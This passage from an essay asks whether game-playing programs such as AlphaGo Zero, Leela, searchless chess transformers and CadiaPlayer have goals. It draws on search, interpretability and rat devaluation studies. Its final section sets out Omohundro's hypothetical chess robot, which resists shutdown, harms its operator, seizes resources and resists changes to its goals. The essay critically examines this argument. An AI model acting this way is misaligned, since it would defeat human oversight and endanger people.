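In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a single network that takes a position and returns a probability for each move and a value between −1 and +1 that estimates who will win. AlphaGo Zero uses both in a *Monte Carlo tree search*. The name comes from older programs that played each line out to the end of the game with quick, partly random moves. AlphaGo Zero uses the network's value instead.

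For every move a in a position s, the program stores the network's probability P(s, a), the number of times the search has tried the move, N(s, a), and the average value found after it, Q(s, a). It then runs many simulations, each in four steps:

1. *Selection.* Starting from the position on the board, the program follows the move with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where U(s, a) = c·P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)) and c is the same for all moves in a position. It does this again at the next position, taking the opponent's side when it is the opponent's turn, until it leaves the part of the tree it has already explored.
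2. *Expansion.* It adds the new position to the tree.
3. *Evaluation.* It runs the network once on that position, and stores the probabilities for the moves there.
4. *Backup.* It goes back along the line, adds 1 to each N, and updates each Q to include the new value.

Q is higher for moves that have turned out well, and U is higher for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

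Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B 0.2. For simplicity, c is 1 and an untried move has a Q of 0.

| Simulation | Q + U for A | Q + U for B | Move followed | Value found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | A | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | A | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.03 | 0.20 | B | +0.3 |
| 4 | −0.03 | 0.40 | B | +0.3 |
| 5 | −0.03 | 0.37 | B | +0.3 |

The second simulation reaches a strong reply to A, and the search turns to B. If B's values stay at +0.3, B gets eight of the first ten visits and the program plays it. The network alone would have played A. Q is an average, whereas minimax uses the worst outcome. The difference shrinks as the search goes on, because the selection rule sends more and more simulations to the opponent's best reply.

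None of these steps changes the weights, and the counts and averages are working state. During training, however, the developers also used the search to teach the network. AlphaGo Zero played against itself, starting from random weights and knowing only the rules, and after each round of games an algorithm adjusted the weights to reduce

l = (z − v)² − Σ π_a log p_a + λ‖θ‖²

Here v is the network's value for a position and z is +1 or −1, depending on who won. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities p match π, the share of visits that the search gave each move. The last term keeps the weights θ small. The network learned to predict how often a search would visit each move, and the improved network then made later searches better. The final version trained for about 40 days on 29 million games.

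### The same weights without the search

Silver and colleagues then held a tournament in which each program had five seconds a move. They also entered the trained network by itself, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability.

| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat leading professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
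| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

The search adds 2,130 Elo points. On the usual Elo formula, the network alone has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(2130/400)) against the full program, or about one win in 210,000 games. Nobody played that many games, and the ratings link the two players through opponents of intermediate strength, so the figure shows only that the network alone would practically always lose.

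But the network alone is only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, so it would be expected to score about 37 per cent against a program that searched using 176 graphics processors. A player of that strength must be winning games from positions that nobody prepared it for. Without search, the program can beat a smaller range of opponents, but it is still very different from Shannon's random player. Both versions therefore pursue a win by the plasticity-and-persistence test, though the version without search does so over a smaller range. Because their networks are frozen, both count against the current-learning and self-modification claims, but not against the learning-history claim.

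### Exchanging search for training

Since AlphaGo Zero's network learned from searches, more training might make up for less search during play. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this tradeoff in Hex, a game in which two players place tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their two sides wins. He trained about 200 networks with the method of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess. He saved 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training and rated them by playing them against one another.

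Jones trained every network with a search of 64 positions per move, then varied the search in play from 1 to 512 positions for a selection of snapshots on the 9 × 9 board. The same frozen snapshot became much stronger with a larger search, up to a plateau. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reanalyses some of these results, points out that the search used in training stayed the same, so the differences in strength come entirely from the search in play.

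Jones found that a player trained with ten times as much computing could be equally strong with about a fifteenth as much computing during play. If each position takes the same amount of computing to evaluate, a player that needed to search 60 positions per move would then need to search only about four. Search can't be reduced below one position per move, at which point the network plays alone.

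Jones had expected computation during play to be much more effective than the same amount of computation during training. His explanation for the result is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve the network's response to every position it might meet. Training is done once, but the search has to be repeated at every move.

The rate comes from one game on a small board, where a modest network can learn to play perfectly, so it may not hold in chess. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar regularities in Connect Four and Pentago, but these concern how strength grows with training and network size. Even so, Jones's result undermines any inference from a player's strength to its method, because two Hex players may have the same rating even though one searches hundreds of positions and the other searches none.

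### Chess with no search procedure

The networks in AlphaGo Zero and Jones's players were trained to guide a search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a *transformer* to play chess without search. A transformer, the type of network behind most of today's language models, passes information between the parts of its input through a series of layers.

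The training data came from 10 million games between people on Lichess. For each legal move in about 530 million positions, Stockfish 16 ran for a twentieth of a second to estimate the chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish almost 8,900 days. The largest transformer, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates. In play, the program gives the transformer the current position with each legal move in turn and chooses the move with the highest prediction, without generating the position that would follow.

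The transformer could not have played well by recalling its training positions. It solved 95.4 per cent of a set of 10,000 puzzles, finding every move of each solution, although only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data. Ruoss and colleagues compared it with AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, each with and without search. "Policy alone" in the table means that the program plays the network's most probable move. "Value alone" means that it tries each legal move and compares the network's values for the resulting positions, a one-ply search in Shannon's sense.

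| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy alone | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value alone | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy alone | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value alone | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, as used for the estimates | 2,711 | 99.8% |

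Search helps in chess as it does in Go. Leela's policy alone has an expected score of about 4 per cent against Leela with 400 simulations, and AlphaZero's policy alone has about 2 per cent against AlphaZero with the same number. The table doesn't include a version of the transformer with search. The transformer comes close to AlphaZero with search on the puzzles, but is over 400 Elo points below the Stockfish that supplied its training data.

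On Lichess, the transformer reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. People usually resign when they are losing badly, while programs play on. Programs may also punish the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and the two groups' ratings may be hard to compare.

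The first of these reasons matters because the transformer had trouble finishing won games. In training, every forced mate counted as a 100 per cent chance of winning, whether it took three moves or thirty, so the program could switch from one winning plan to another between moves and eventually fail to win. Ruoss and colleagues added a rule to prevent this. When the five best moves all had predictions above 99 per cent and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the program played the one that Stockfish rated highest. A second rule checked whether a move would make a position occur for the third time, since the transformer received no information about earlier positions.

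So the searchless player had help from a searching engine in exactly the positions closest to a win. This casts little doubt on its middlegame strength, since it had to reach those winning positions by itself. But it weakens the case that the unaided network persists in pursuing checkmate. The cause may be the training data rather than the lack of search, because the data didn't favor quicker mates over slower ones. A search would have made up for this by finding the mate.

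*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, describes transformers designed specifically for chess. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that these outperform their own network at a similar size and with less computation. One of the Leela transformers found the only drawing move in a fortress and scored the position as a draw. Stockfish had trouble with positions of this kind despite its search. The Leela team chose the position as an illustration, so it doesn't show how reliably the network recognises fortresses.

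### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

There is evidence that Leela's policy network looks ahead during the game, and doesn't rely only on the looking ahead done earlier, when Stockfish or a tree search produced the training data for these programs. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the inside of the network with the search switched off. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, which makes it easier to study.

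In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook mates on h4. A network might choose the knight move because such sacrifices often work in similar positions, or because of the rook move that follows. If the second is true, information about h4 should affect the choice of the knight move.

Jenner and colleagues needed positions that the network was unlikely to solve by appearance alone. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and discarded those in which a much smaller network gave any of the winning side's moves more than a 10 per cent chance. They kept only puzzles that Leela's network solved and in which the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5 per cent.

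Their first experiment used *activation patching*. They made a small change to the position, such as removing a pawn, that ruined the solution but barely affected the smaller network. Then they ran Leela's network on the original position, but replaced the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the altered position. When they did this in layer 10 to the square of the player's *next* move (h4 in the example), the average effect was large enough to reduce a 50 per cent probability for the correct move to 13 per cent. Patching even the most damaging unrelated square would on average have reduced it only to about 37 per cent.

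Jenner and colleagues next looked at the *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one square to another. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the square of the later move to the square of the first. They set this connection, one of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this was enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less. Setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero had much less effect. They also found heads that follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When they stopped the relevant heads from carrying information out of the later move's square, the drop was at least as large in 60 per cent of the longer puzzles.

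Finally, they trained a *probe*, a small program for reading information from the network's internal numbers. It predicted the third move in the line, which is the player's second, with 92 per cent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on a network with random weights, so the probe was not working out the move itself. But a probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the interventions are better evidence.

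The choice of puzzles limits how far these results generalize. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47 per cent of the original puzzles. In the remaining selected puzzles, the effects were weaker and the single connection in layer 12 mattered less than the head's other connections combined. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position. They studied only one line of play at a time, so they did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search.

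In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves that the network rated almost equally. Disturbing the square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line, as one would expect if it weighs each move by what comes after it. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh plies, though a probe could barely detect the seventh.

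Cruz's results give less support to the view that the network uses a general search procedure. The effects depended heavily on the pattern of squares in the puzzle, and one head mattered more when the line ended in checkmate while another mattered more when it did not. Disturbing the squares of the opponent's replies had no significant direct effect when those squares differed from the player's own, although probes could find some information about them. Minimax depends on the opponent's replies, so the network is probably not doing anything like a small-scale version of Shannon's procedure. Cruz says he cannot tell whether he has found true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

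Two further studies add evidence but don't settle the question. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke Leela's internal computation into simpler pathways, some of which correspond to tactical considerations that they could check by intervention. They report that the network processes considerations in parallel, which fits Cruz's finding better than a step-by-step search would. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that a frozen network relies on later layers when it plays at a higher skill level, and compares this with how human players plan further ahead as they improve, although a later layer need not correspond to a later move.

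### Solutions that the network finds and does not play

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, showed that the network often does not play the wins it finds. They fed the numbers from each layer straight to the output stage to see which move the network would have played if its computation had ended there. In games between these shortened networks, ratings rose from 351 with no layers to 2,268 with all fifteen. In many puzzles, however, the output from an intermediate layer was the right move, but the complete network played a different one. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*.

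They collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved, using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues. They included a puzzle only if the network would find the rest of the win when given the first move. The earlier experiments gave similar results on these puzzles. The square of the later move still mattered, and a probe could still read that move with up to 79 per cent accuracy. The look-ahead was therefore working, so something else must have changed the network's choice of move.

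The change seems to come from a preference for safe moves. In 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues tested this explanation by shifting the numbers in layer 13 so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On Ruoss and colleagues' set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 that it had previously missed and missed 129 that it had previously solved. Safe moves are presumably right in most games, but puzzles reward sacrifices unusually often.

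Sandmann and colleagues checked whether training had rewarded the network's mistakes on the forgotten puzzles by running on them the same search that had produced the training data. On average, the search gave 93 per cent of its visits to the correct move, so training on these positions would have taught the network to play it. In 97 per cent of cases, the network's value output also rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network played. Comparing those two positions would have corrected most of the mistakes, but a network playing by its policy alone never makes that comparison. With enough search, the full engine finds the solutions.

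### Search, look-ahead and strength

A program plays "without search" if it generates no future positions and runs no tree search. Its network's own computation may still take future moves into account, as Leela's sometimes does. As in runtime search, a later move then affects the choice of the present one. But Leela's look-ahead has to fit into fifteen layers, while a tree search with the same network can continue for as long as there is time on the clock. Nobody has shown that Leela's network constructs whole positions or works through the opponent's replies.

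We also can't infer look-ahead from strength. An endgame table shows this in principle, and the point also applies to networks far too small to contain one. Jenner and colleagues note that the transformer of Ruoss and colleagues resembles Leela's network in design and strength, and so may have learned to look ahead too. This is reasonable, but testing it would require experiments on that transformer. Ruoss and colleagues did compare smaller networks with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. Those with eight or more layers solved about 80 per cent of the puzzles, while those with two or four solved at most 55 per cent. This is only weak evidence of look-ahead, because extra layers leave more room both for step-by-step calculation and for recognising complicated patterns.

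*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) studies the behaviour of a transformer trained only to copy moves. The transformer played legal and often sound moves in positions very unlike its training data, so it had learned more than familiar patterns. It adapted less well than searching programs to chess variants, where the habits it had learned no longer fit.

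These results make Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer hard to apply to a frozen network. A few lines of ordinary code around Ruoss and colleagues' transformer compare its predictions for all legal moves and pick the highest, which is arguably a search through possible outputs. Leela's policy network has no such loop, because it gives every move a probability at once, yet there is better evidence that future moves influence its choice. As with the two kinds of endgame table, it would be odd if having a goal depended on this loop.

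The forgotten puzzles raise a different difficulty, because the network's intermediate layers find a forced win but the network plays another move. If we identify its goal with what the look-ahead finds, we predict the wrong move. If we infer the goal from the moves instead, we have to say that the network sometimes aims at safety when it could win. It seems better to treat these moves as mistakes in the pursuit of a win, because the same network values the winning position more highly and goes on to win if someone plays the first move for it.

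## Chess variants and general game players: a new goal without retraining

A frozen network's goal is hard to locate, because training has spread whatever the network contains about winning across millions of weights. In a hand-written search program, the goal lies in the scores that the search compares, and a person can change those scores and see how the program then plays. Chess variants offer many such changes. In antichess, for example, a player wins by losing all their pieces, so a program that plays both games pursues nearly opposite results with the same kind of search.

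### The small tree with every score negated

In the two-move tree from Shannon's design, White could take a protected pawn with his queen (A) or make a quiet move (B), and minimax chose B because A could lose the queen. Now suppose both players are trying to lose material. The moves stay the same, but every score changes sign.

| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
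| A | +8 (Black takes the queen) | −1 (Black leaves it) | −1 |
| B | 0 (Black defends his king) | −3 (Black exposes his king) | −3 |

In the new game, Black no longer wants to capture the queen, so after A he leaves it on the board. White is stuck with an extra pawn, which makes A worth −1. B is worth −3, so the program switches from B to A. It uses the same procedure as before, although it has never played the new game.

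However, the −3 comes from the penalty for an exposed king, which has nothing to do with losing material. Without it, both replies to B score 0 and the program should play B after all. The search used the new scores at once, but one of them still included a penalty from the old game.

Real antichess also requires players to capture when they can. White would have to make a capture, so the quiet move B would be illegal, and after A, Black would have to take the queen or make another capture. Changing the game can therefore affect the legal moves, the final results and the estimates for unfinished positions. The rules determine the first two, and a search can apply the rules as soon as it has them. But somebody has to rewrite the estimates or train a network to produce them.

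### Fairy-Stockfish

Fairy-Stockfish, an open-source engine derived from Stockfish, plays many chess variants, and users can define others by writing their rules in a configuration file. Fairy-Max, an older program, lets users alter how pieces move by editing a text file, without changing the program, according to *Fairy-Max* on The Chess Variant Pages. Programmers had to write new code for a set of variants from a Google DeepMind paper, and the grandmaster Matthew Sadler told readers in *Chess variants* that they needed a newer build of Fairy-Stockfish than the usual download to play them. Even then, the engine didn't have to learn the rules from experience.

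Training greatly improves the engine's play. Fairy-Stockfish's *Playing strength* rates it at around 3,800 among shogi engines when it uses a trained network, and at an estimated 2,700 when it uses its hand-written evaluation. With a gap of 1,100 points, the weaker version's expected score against the stronger is about 0.2 per cent. Each variant needs its own network, and the instructions on PyChess, a website for playing variants, are to download a separate file for each one. But even the weaker version plays shogi at the level of a top amateur or a professional, which it could not do if it were still pursuing the wrong result.

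Antichess provides similar evidence. An earlier version of Fairy-Stockfish's documentation did not include antichess among the six variants it listed as having strong networks, so the engine presumably played it using an evaluation function that people had written for the purpose. According to the same documentation, the engine's strength in antichess was still within 200 points of a version of Stockfish made for such variants.

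### Programs that receive the rules before play

The developers of Fairy-Stockfish know most of the games it will play, but in *general game playing*, developers have to write a program without knowing the game. The Logic Group at Stanford University set up an annual competition for such programs, first held in 2005. Before each match, a server sends every program its side and the rules, written in a logical language, and starts a preparation clock. When that runs out, play begins, and a second clock limits the time for each move. Certain keywords in the rules identify the legal moves, the end of the game and the players' scores, which range from 0 to 100. The organisers disguise all the other words, so a program can't rely on recognising a term such as "pawn".

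Björnsson and Finnsson (2009), in *CADIAPLAYER*, give the rules of tic-tac-toe as an example. One rule awards the player with crosses 100 points for a line of crosses, and another awards him 0 for a line of noughts. If we swap those numbers for both players, the rules describe the reversed game from Shah's example, and the program that reads them doesn't have to be changed.

Their own program, CadiaPlayer, uses a Monte Carlo tree search like AlphaGo Zero's, but without a network. Its bonus for rarely tried moves therefore depends only on the number of visits to the position, N(s), and to the move, N(s, a):

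C·√(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

C was 40 in the experiments, so after 100 visits to a position, a move tried 50 times gets a bonus of 12 points and a move tried 5 times gets 38. Once a simulated game leaves the tree, CadiaPlayer makes random moves for all the players until the game ends, then scores the result by the game's rules. It needs no evaluation function because every average comes from finished games. It also keeps a separate tree for each opponent, since in some games one player's gain is not necessarily another's loss.

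CadiaPlayer won the competition in 2007 and 2008. The preliminary rounds in 2007 included over 40 games. In the second half of those rounds, which used more complex games, CadiaPlayer scored more than 85 per cent of the available points, while its closest rivals all scored well under 70. The finals are weaker evidence, as Björnsson and Finnsson acknowledge, because each knockout round has only a handful of games. CADIA (2011), the laboratory at Reykjavik University that developed the program, reports that it placed sixth in 2009 and third in 2010, by which time most of its competitors had also adopted Monte Carlo tree search. CadiaPlayer won again in 2012.

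Random play can badly mislead the program. Björnsson and Finnsson give an example from Breakthrough, a game on a chessboard in which the first player to reach the far side wins. Black considers pushing an advanced piece one square further. White has one good reply, capturing the piece, and loses with any other. Random simulations mostly miss the capture, so the push looks excellent. CadiaPlayer also had trouble with some slow, chess-like games, where random play continues for a long time without a result. In both cases the program is pursuing the right result but cannot judge which moves lead to it.

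To correct the first problem, a later version keeps the average result of each move across all positions, much as Stockfish does in its history tables, and uses these averages to make better moves more likely in the simulations. This version won 89 per cent of its games against the plain one in Breakthrough, but only 49 per cent in Connect-4. The learning is short-lived, as in Stockfish. Finnsson and Björnsson (2010), in *CadiaPlayer*, explain that it has to happen during play because there is no earlier opportunity. This learning can't give the program its goal, since the plain version lacks these averages and still plays for whatever result the rules reward.

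When the rules arrive, CadiaPlayer translates them into program code, compiles the code and loads it, which makes its search faster. In a sense it adds instructions to itself before every game, and this is a better argument for the self-modification claim. But the program could instead keep the rules as data and consult them whenever it needed a legal move or a score, and with enough extra time its search would find the same moves. The choice between these two methods doesn't change its goal, just as the file format of a tablebase doesn't change the goal of a chess engine that uses it.

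### AlphaZero's nine variants

DeepMind's Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), by contrast, retrained AlphaZero for each of the nine chess variants they studied in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*. The variants included one without castling, one in which pawns can move sideways, and one in which a player wins by stalemating the opponent. For each variant, they trained a new network from scratch for a million steps. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, then helped them assess the games.

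The stalemate variant is the most relevant here because it keeps the legal moves of ordinary chess and only changes stalemate from a draw to a win. After training, AlphaZero played 10,000 games against itself at one second per move, and 37 per cent of the wins came by stalemate. This figure overstates how much the rule matters, because AlphaZero often gave stalemate when it could have given checkmate. Kramnik thought the change had little effect on the opening and middlegame.

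Tomašev and colleagues also compared the opening moves that the networks favour. From their figures, a typical opening line from the network for ordinary chess is about 13 times less probable under the stalemate network, and about 33 billion times less probable under the network for sideways pawns. The value of the pieces changed in a similar way. They estimated piece values from the results of AlphaZero's games, counting a pawn as 1:

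| Game | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| Stalemate wins | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Pawns can move sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

An evaluation function written for ordinary chess would need only small corrections if stalemate became a win. If pawns could move sideways, it would overrate a knight by more than the value of a pawn. So changing how the pieces move can make an evaluation function less accurate than changing what counts as winning does.

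The researchers trained a network from scratch for each set of rules, which was a sensible way to find out what very strong play would look like under those rules. They did not measure how well the network for ordinary chess would play if its search used the new rules, so the study does not show that AlphaZero's search needs a new network before it can pursue a new result. With the old network and the new rules, the program could presumably recognise a winning stalemate once its search reached one, but would misjudge positions where the stalemate was still far away. The tests on chess variants mentioned earlier, in which a searchless transformer adapted less well than programs that search, fit this expectation.

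### Rats, levers and sugar

Psychologists have a test for goal-directed action that depends on the same kind of change. They call it *outcome devaluation*. An early version is the experiment by Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), which Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe:

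1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets.
2. The experimenters gave some of the rats pellets together with an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several repetitions these rats ate fewer pellets. Other rats had the pellets and the illness at separate times.
3. The rats could then press the lever again, but no pellets came. The rats that had fallen ill after eating pellets pressed it less than the others.

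The last step must not include pellets, because otherwise a rat might press the lever as before, get a pellet it disliked, and gradually stop. Without pellets, the rat has to combine two things it already knows, that the lever produces pellets and that the pellets are now unpleasant. An action that changes under these conditions is *goal-directed*, and one that doesn't is a *habit*.

Rats can pursue a goal or act from habit. Drummond and Niv (2024), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, contrast short training, for example four daily sessions, with fifteen sessions, after which rats keep pressing for food they no longer want. Training conditions also matter. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes rats that could earn food only while a tone was on and remained sensitive to devaluation after 66 sessions.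 In later experiments, a habit formed when every tone brought food but not when only half of them did. Researchers still use the devaluation test. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training pressed a lever less after filling up on the flavour they had earned than on another one.

Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), explained the two patterns with ideas from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from rewards. A *model-based* system stores what each action leads to and works out each action's value by searching through the possible consequences. A *model-free* system stores only a value for each action, which summarizes the rewards that have followed it.

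Suppose a rat has to press a lever and then put its head into a food tray, and the food is worth 1. A model-based system stores the sequence "press, food arrives, enter tray, eat", with a 1 at the end. If illness reduces the value of the food to 0, the next search gives pressing a value of 0 as well. A model-free system has stored a 1 for pressing and a 1 for entering the tray, and neither number changes. It can correct them only through *prediction errors*:

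error = reward received + stored value of the next situation − stored value of the action

Suppose each error changes the stored value by half the error's size. The next time the rat presses the lever, the error is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, so pressing keeps its value. The rat then eats the worthless food, and the value of entering the tray falls to 0.5. Pressing produces an error only on the following attempt, 0 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which reduces its value to 0.75. Drummond and Niv point out that the system can't skip these steps, because it doesn't store the separate parts that made up the original value.

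Both systems learn from experience, but they differ in how they use what they have learned when they choose. In some experiments by Balleine and Dickinson, devaluation reduced lever pressing only if the rats tasted the sugar again after their illness and so found out that they disliked it. Rescorla obtained the effect without this step. Balleine and colleagues report that actions close to the reward, such as entering the tray, tend to change immediately, while earlier actions may need the extra tasting. So some rats do have to learn the new value of the outcome, but what matters for chess programs is that they don't have to practise the action again.

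### Applying the test to game programs

CadiaPlayer clearly passes the devaluation test. If the organisers swap the scores for winning and losing, it favours different moves from its first simulations under the new rules. A hand-written chess engine passes in lines that its search can follow to the end of the game. Elsewhere it relies on estimates, which work somewhat like the values in a model-free system and can be just as out of date. Drummond and Niv compare rats with expert chess players, who rely on their knowledge of good positions in the middlegame and calculate the relevant lines when the end is near. The comparison suits engines even better, because an engine uses both methods within a single search.

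A stored policy fails this test because it contains no results to change. Shah's table of tic-tac-toe moves failed for this reason when the rules were reversed, and so does a frozen policy network that plays its most probable move. By this test, AlphaGo Zero's network on its own has only habits, although it passes the plasticity-and-persistence test. But psychologists draw their distinction within behaviour that gets animals food, and a habit in their sense can still serve an end very well.

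With a tablebase that stores values, one could negate every value and let the player choose the highest. Many of its moves would change at once, but often to the wrong ones. In the small tree with only material counted, a table for the original game would contain −8 for A and 0 for B. Negated, these become +8 and 0, so the player takes the pawn in order to lose its queen. But Black is now trying to lose material too, and leaves the queen alone. A new search would have found that A is worth −1 and B is worth 0. The stored −8 was calculated on the assumption that Black wanted the queen, and the table has no record of the other reply. Drummond and Niv describe this problem for stored values in animals.

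People who want a tablebase for another game therefore have to compute a new one. The documentation of python-chess, a programming library, mentions separate tablebases for suicide chess and giveaway chess. In both games, a player tries to lose all his pieces. The rules differ mainly in who wins when a player has no legal move.

### A goal that anyone can swap

If someone can make CadiaPlayer play to lose by exchanging a few numbers in a text, one might doubt that winning was ever its own goal. On this view, the goal belongs to whoever controls the text, and the program is only a tool for carrying it out. Samuel's objection was about where a program's goals come from, while this one is about whether someone else can change them later. A man may get an ambition from his parents, but they can't remove it later by editing a file.

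The rat experiments make this hard to accept as it stands. A few injections were enough to make the rats stop working for sugar, yet psychologists still conclude that they had wanted it before and had been pressing the lever *for* it, because they pressed less when they no longer wanted it. But the injections worked through something the rats already minded, which was being ill. CadiaPlayer has no comparable concern that would explain why it drops one goal and takes up another. One could say that its lasting goal is a high score under whatever rules it has received. That is true of every game it plays, but it doesn't help us predict any move until we know the rules, and then the goal of winning that particular game explains the moves.

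A goal also doesn't become more a system's own by being harder to change. Reversing CadiaPlayer's goal takes a few keystrokes, changing a frozen network's goal takes a new round of training, and changing the goal of a table of moves means working out every entry again. If we judged by difficulty of change, the table would rank highest for having a goal of its own and CadiaPlayer, which searches for its moves, would rank lowest, but the devaluation test suggests the opposite order.

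The objection does show that a search procedure has no goal by itself. It gets one when somebody specifies which results to aim for, so "CadiaPlayer is trying to win" describes the program together with the rules it has loaded. Those rules stay fixed during a game, whatever the opponent plays. If someone replaces them afterwards, the program's next goal changes, but it was still pursuing the earlier one during that game.

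Learning would not protect a program from this kind of interference. Tomašev and colleagues trained a version of AlphaZero under a rule that counts stalemate as a win, and it learned to aim for stalemates. This took a million training steps, whereas CadiaPlayer needs only a new game description, but in both cases people chose the result the program aimed for.

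## Omohundro's chess robot: what real engines do not do to win

CadiaPlayer takes up whatever goal the next set of rules contains. Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, has argued that a powerful chess-playing robot would instead defend the goal it already had. Omohundro (2008) began *The Basic AI Drives* by claiming that such a robot will be dangerous unless people design it very carefully. He predicted that it will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources regardless of the harm to others.

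Ordinary chess engines do none of these things, so someone could use Omohundro's argument to deny that they are trying to win. If anything that is trying to win at chess resists being turned off, and Stockfish doesn't resist, then Stockfish isn't trying to win. Fixed engines would then not be counterexamples to the three claims about learning.

### From a harmless goal to a dangerous robot

Omohundro's fullest version of the argument is in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). He imagines a robot with a utility function that rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot is rational in the economists' sense, which means that it takes the action a with the highest expected utility:

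EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the robot takes action a, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome.

Suppose the robot is about to win a game, after which a roboticist will unplug it for good. It can finish the game and get one win, or it can forfeit by leaving the board to try to stop her. The attempt has a one in ten chance of success, and success would let the robot win 1,000 more games. The expected utility is 1 for finishing the game and 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 for leaving the board, so the robot leaves, even though nobody programmed it to avoid being unplugged. Omohundro adds that if the robot expects her to keep trying, it has a reason to stop her permanently, since a utility function that is only about chess includes no penalty for murder.

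Omohundro derives the other drives the same way. Money and computing power would help the robot win, so it has a reason to rob banks and break into computers. If someone tried to change its utility function so that it also played checkers, it would resist, because the change would make it play less chess. It would also try to improve its own search algorithms, because better search would help it in every later game.

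The self-modification claim requires the robot to change its program before it has a goal, but in this last drive Omohundro's robot changes its program to serve a goal it already has. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave self-improvement a further role. If designers bury a robot's goal in an algorithm, the robot would want to state the goal explicitly so that its later versions would keep to it. The robot in this case also has its goal before it changes its program.

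In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reduces the argument to a conditional: if your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play when you are turned off, then you should try not to be turned off. As a statement of what would serve the goal, this is hard to dispute. But what a robot *should* do to reach its goal may not be what it *will* do. To get from one to the other, the argument has to assume several things about the robot:

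1. Its goal covers more than the game in progress. In the example, it has to count wins in later games.
2. It has a model of the world that includes the plug and the roboticist, and that predicts what will happen to it if she pulls the plug.
3. The actions it can choose from include some that would stop her.
4. It compares those actions with chess moves by how well they serve the goal.
5. Nothing else in its goal, such as a penalty for harming people, outweighs the extra wins.

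Omohundro stated some of these assumptions in the talk. He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions in the world most likely to achieve its goal, and he assumed that it could predict the effects of its actions to some extent. He also limited his claim to "sufficiently powerful" systems. But he applied it to all the systems that speakers at the conference had discussed, whatever their design, and his example makes most people think of a machine that only plays chess.

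### What an engine leaves out

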